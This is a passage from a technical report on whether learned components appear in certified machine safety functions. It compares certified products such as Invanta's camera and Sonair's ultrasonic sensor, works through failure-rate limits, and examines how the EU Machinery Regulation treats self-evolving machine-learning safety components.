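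A network and a laser scanner are more likely to fail independently than two networks, because dark clothing and reflective floors affect them differently. But if either can stop the robot, the robot still stops for every box the scanner detects. To avoid those stops, the network must be able to overrule the scanner, and then a person it mistakes for a box has no protection. Combining the two makes sense if the network finds hazards that the scanner misses, but it does not prevent needless stops, and avoiding those is the main commercial reason for using a network.

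### Which certified products contain a learned component

Several companies announced certified safety products in 2025 and 2026, often alongside claims about AI. But a certificate applies to a particular function, and a machine can contain AI unrelated to that function.

| Product | Certification | Is a learned part inside the certified function? |
|---|---|---|
| Invanta NeuraSafe camera | SIL 1 | Probably |
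| Sonair ADAR One ultrasonic sensor | SIL 2, PL d | No, judging by how it works |
| Sensory Robotics SR-1 | UL | None described |
| Mantis MR-1 robot arm | ISO 10218-1, ISO 13849-1 | Unclear |
| Embotech driverless tractor | EC type-examination | Unclear |

The Czech company Invanta has the clearest claim to a certified learned safety function. *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) reports SIL 1 certification under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, for the company's sensor, which stops a machine when it detects a person in a critical zone. Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier and confirms that AI distinguishes people from material. Neither account describes the certificate's scope. If it covers the whole function, it includes the network, but a certificate for only the hardware and the stop output would be much weaker evidence that a learned safety function has been certified.

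SIL 1 would not be enough for the warehouse robot's protective stop, which needs performance level d, but it is still demanding for a camera. If six people an hour enter the danger zone, the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows the camera to miss one person in 600,000. Invanta gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how the assessor dealt with this limit.

Sonair's sensor has a better-documented certificate. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates it SC 2 and performance level d in category 2, with 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If it replaced the laser scanner on the warehouse robot, the protective stop's total rate of dangerous failures would rise from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still within level d.

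According to Sonair's *ADAR One user manual*, the sensor sends out an ultrasonic pulse and calculates distance from the echo's return time, and direction from the small differences in arrival time between its receivers. It then compares the resulting points with a protective zone. None of these steps requires training. Sonair's *2D sees a slice* also advertises "deterministic processing", but that alone would not rule out a neural network, since a network with fixed parameters is deterministic too.

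Sonair's certification took a lot of work even without a learned component. Sandven says the company paused all other development for a long stretch and the final documentation ran to many thousands of pages. Sonair also had to restate the optical detection tests in acoustic terms, using IEC 62998. Its *EU Declaration of Conformity* lists that specification alongside IEC 61496-1. A manufacturer of a learned detector could probably follow the same route for the detection tests, but would still have to explain how the network got its parameters.

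Published descriptions of the other products contain little information about the use of AI in safety functions. Sensory Robotics (2026) describes its SR-1 as a system that slows or stops a robot using 3D time-of-flight sensing, which measures distance from the travel time of light. TechIntelPro's *Mantis MR-1 First Fenceless High-Speed Robot Certified* (2026) attributes the arm's performance to "Physical AI" and proximity detection. Rocking Robots names the standards and the Finnish certifier, but does not describe AI's role in the certified functions. The arm could use AI to plan its movements and a conventional proximity sensor to stop. It is also unclear whether AI is part of the safety functions in Embotech's tractor, which EVMagz reports may operate without a driver in gated industrial sites.

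Two other announcements are easy to misread. LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* advertises a camera that recognises people and warns a vehicle's driver, but braking the vehicle is still an aim. TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle document on AI safety, to the Chinese car maker Dongfeng. The certificate covers a development centre's management processes, not any vehicle or network.

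### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive, under which exida certified Sonair's sensor. Certification bodies have already started issuing certificates under the new regulation. TÜV SÜD's certificate for a Pilz safety relay, for example, is legally valid from that date.

Part A of Annex I to the Regulation lists six categories of product that always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised for this work. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Another is machinery with such systems built in, but the notified body assesses only those systems, not the rest of the machine.

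A learned planner outside the safety function is not in either category, because it does not ensure a safety function. Keeping the planner outside therefore has a legal advantage as well as a technical one.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a person detector whose parameters stay fixed after training. The term could apply only to components that continue to learn in service, which TR 5469 rules out for safety functions anyway, or it could also include behaviour that developed during training. The difference may matter less than it seems, because Part B of the same annex includes protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers of these devices can avoid using a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

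The Regulation also requires control systems to be designed so that a machine with self-evolving behaviour does not act outside its defined task and movement space, and so that people can correct it at any time. The machine must also record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. For a person detector, these records would be most useful after an accident. They would help much less in finding near misses, because the detector records an empty aisle when it overlooks a worker.
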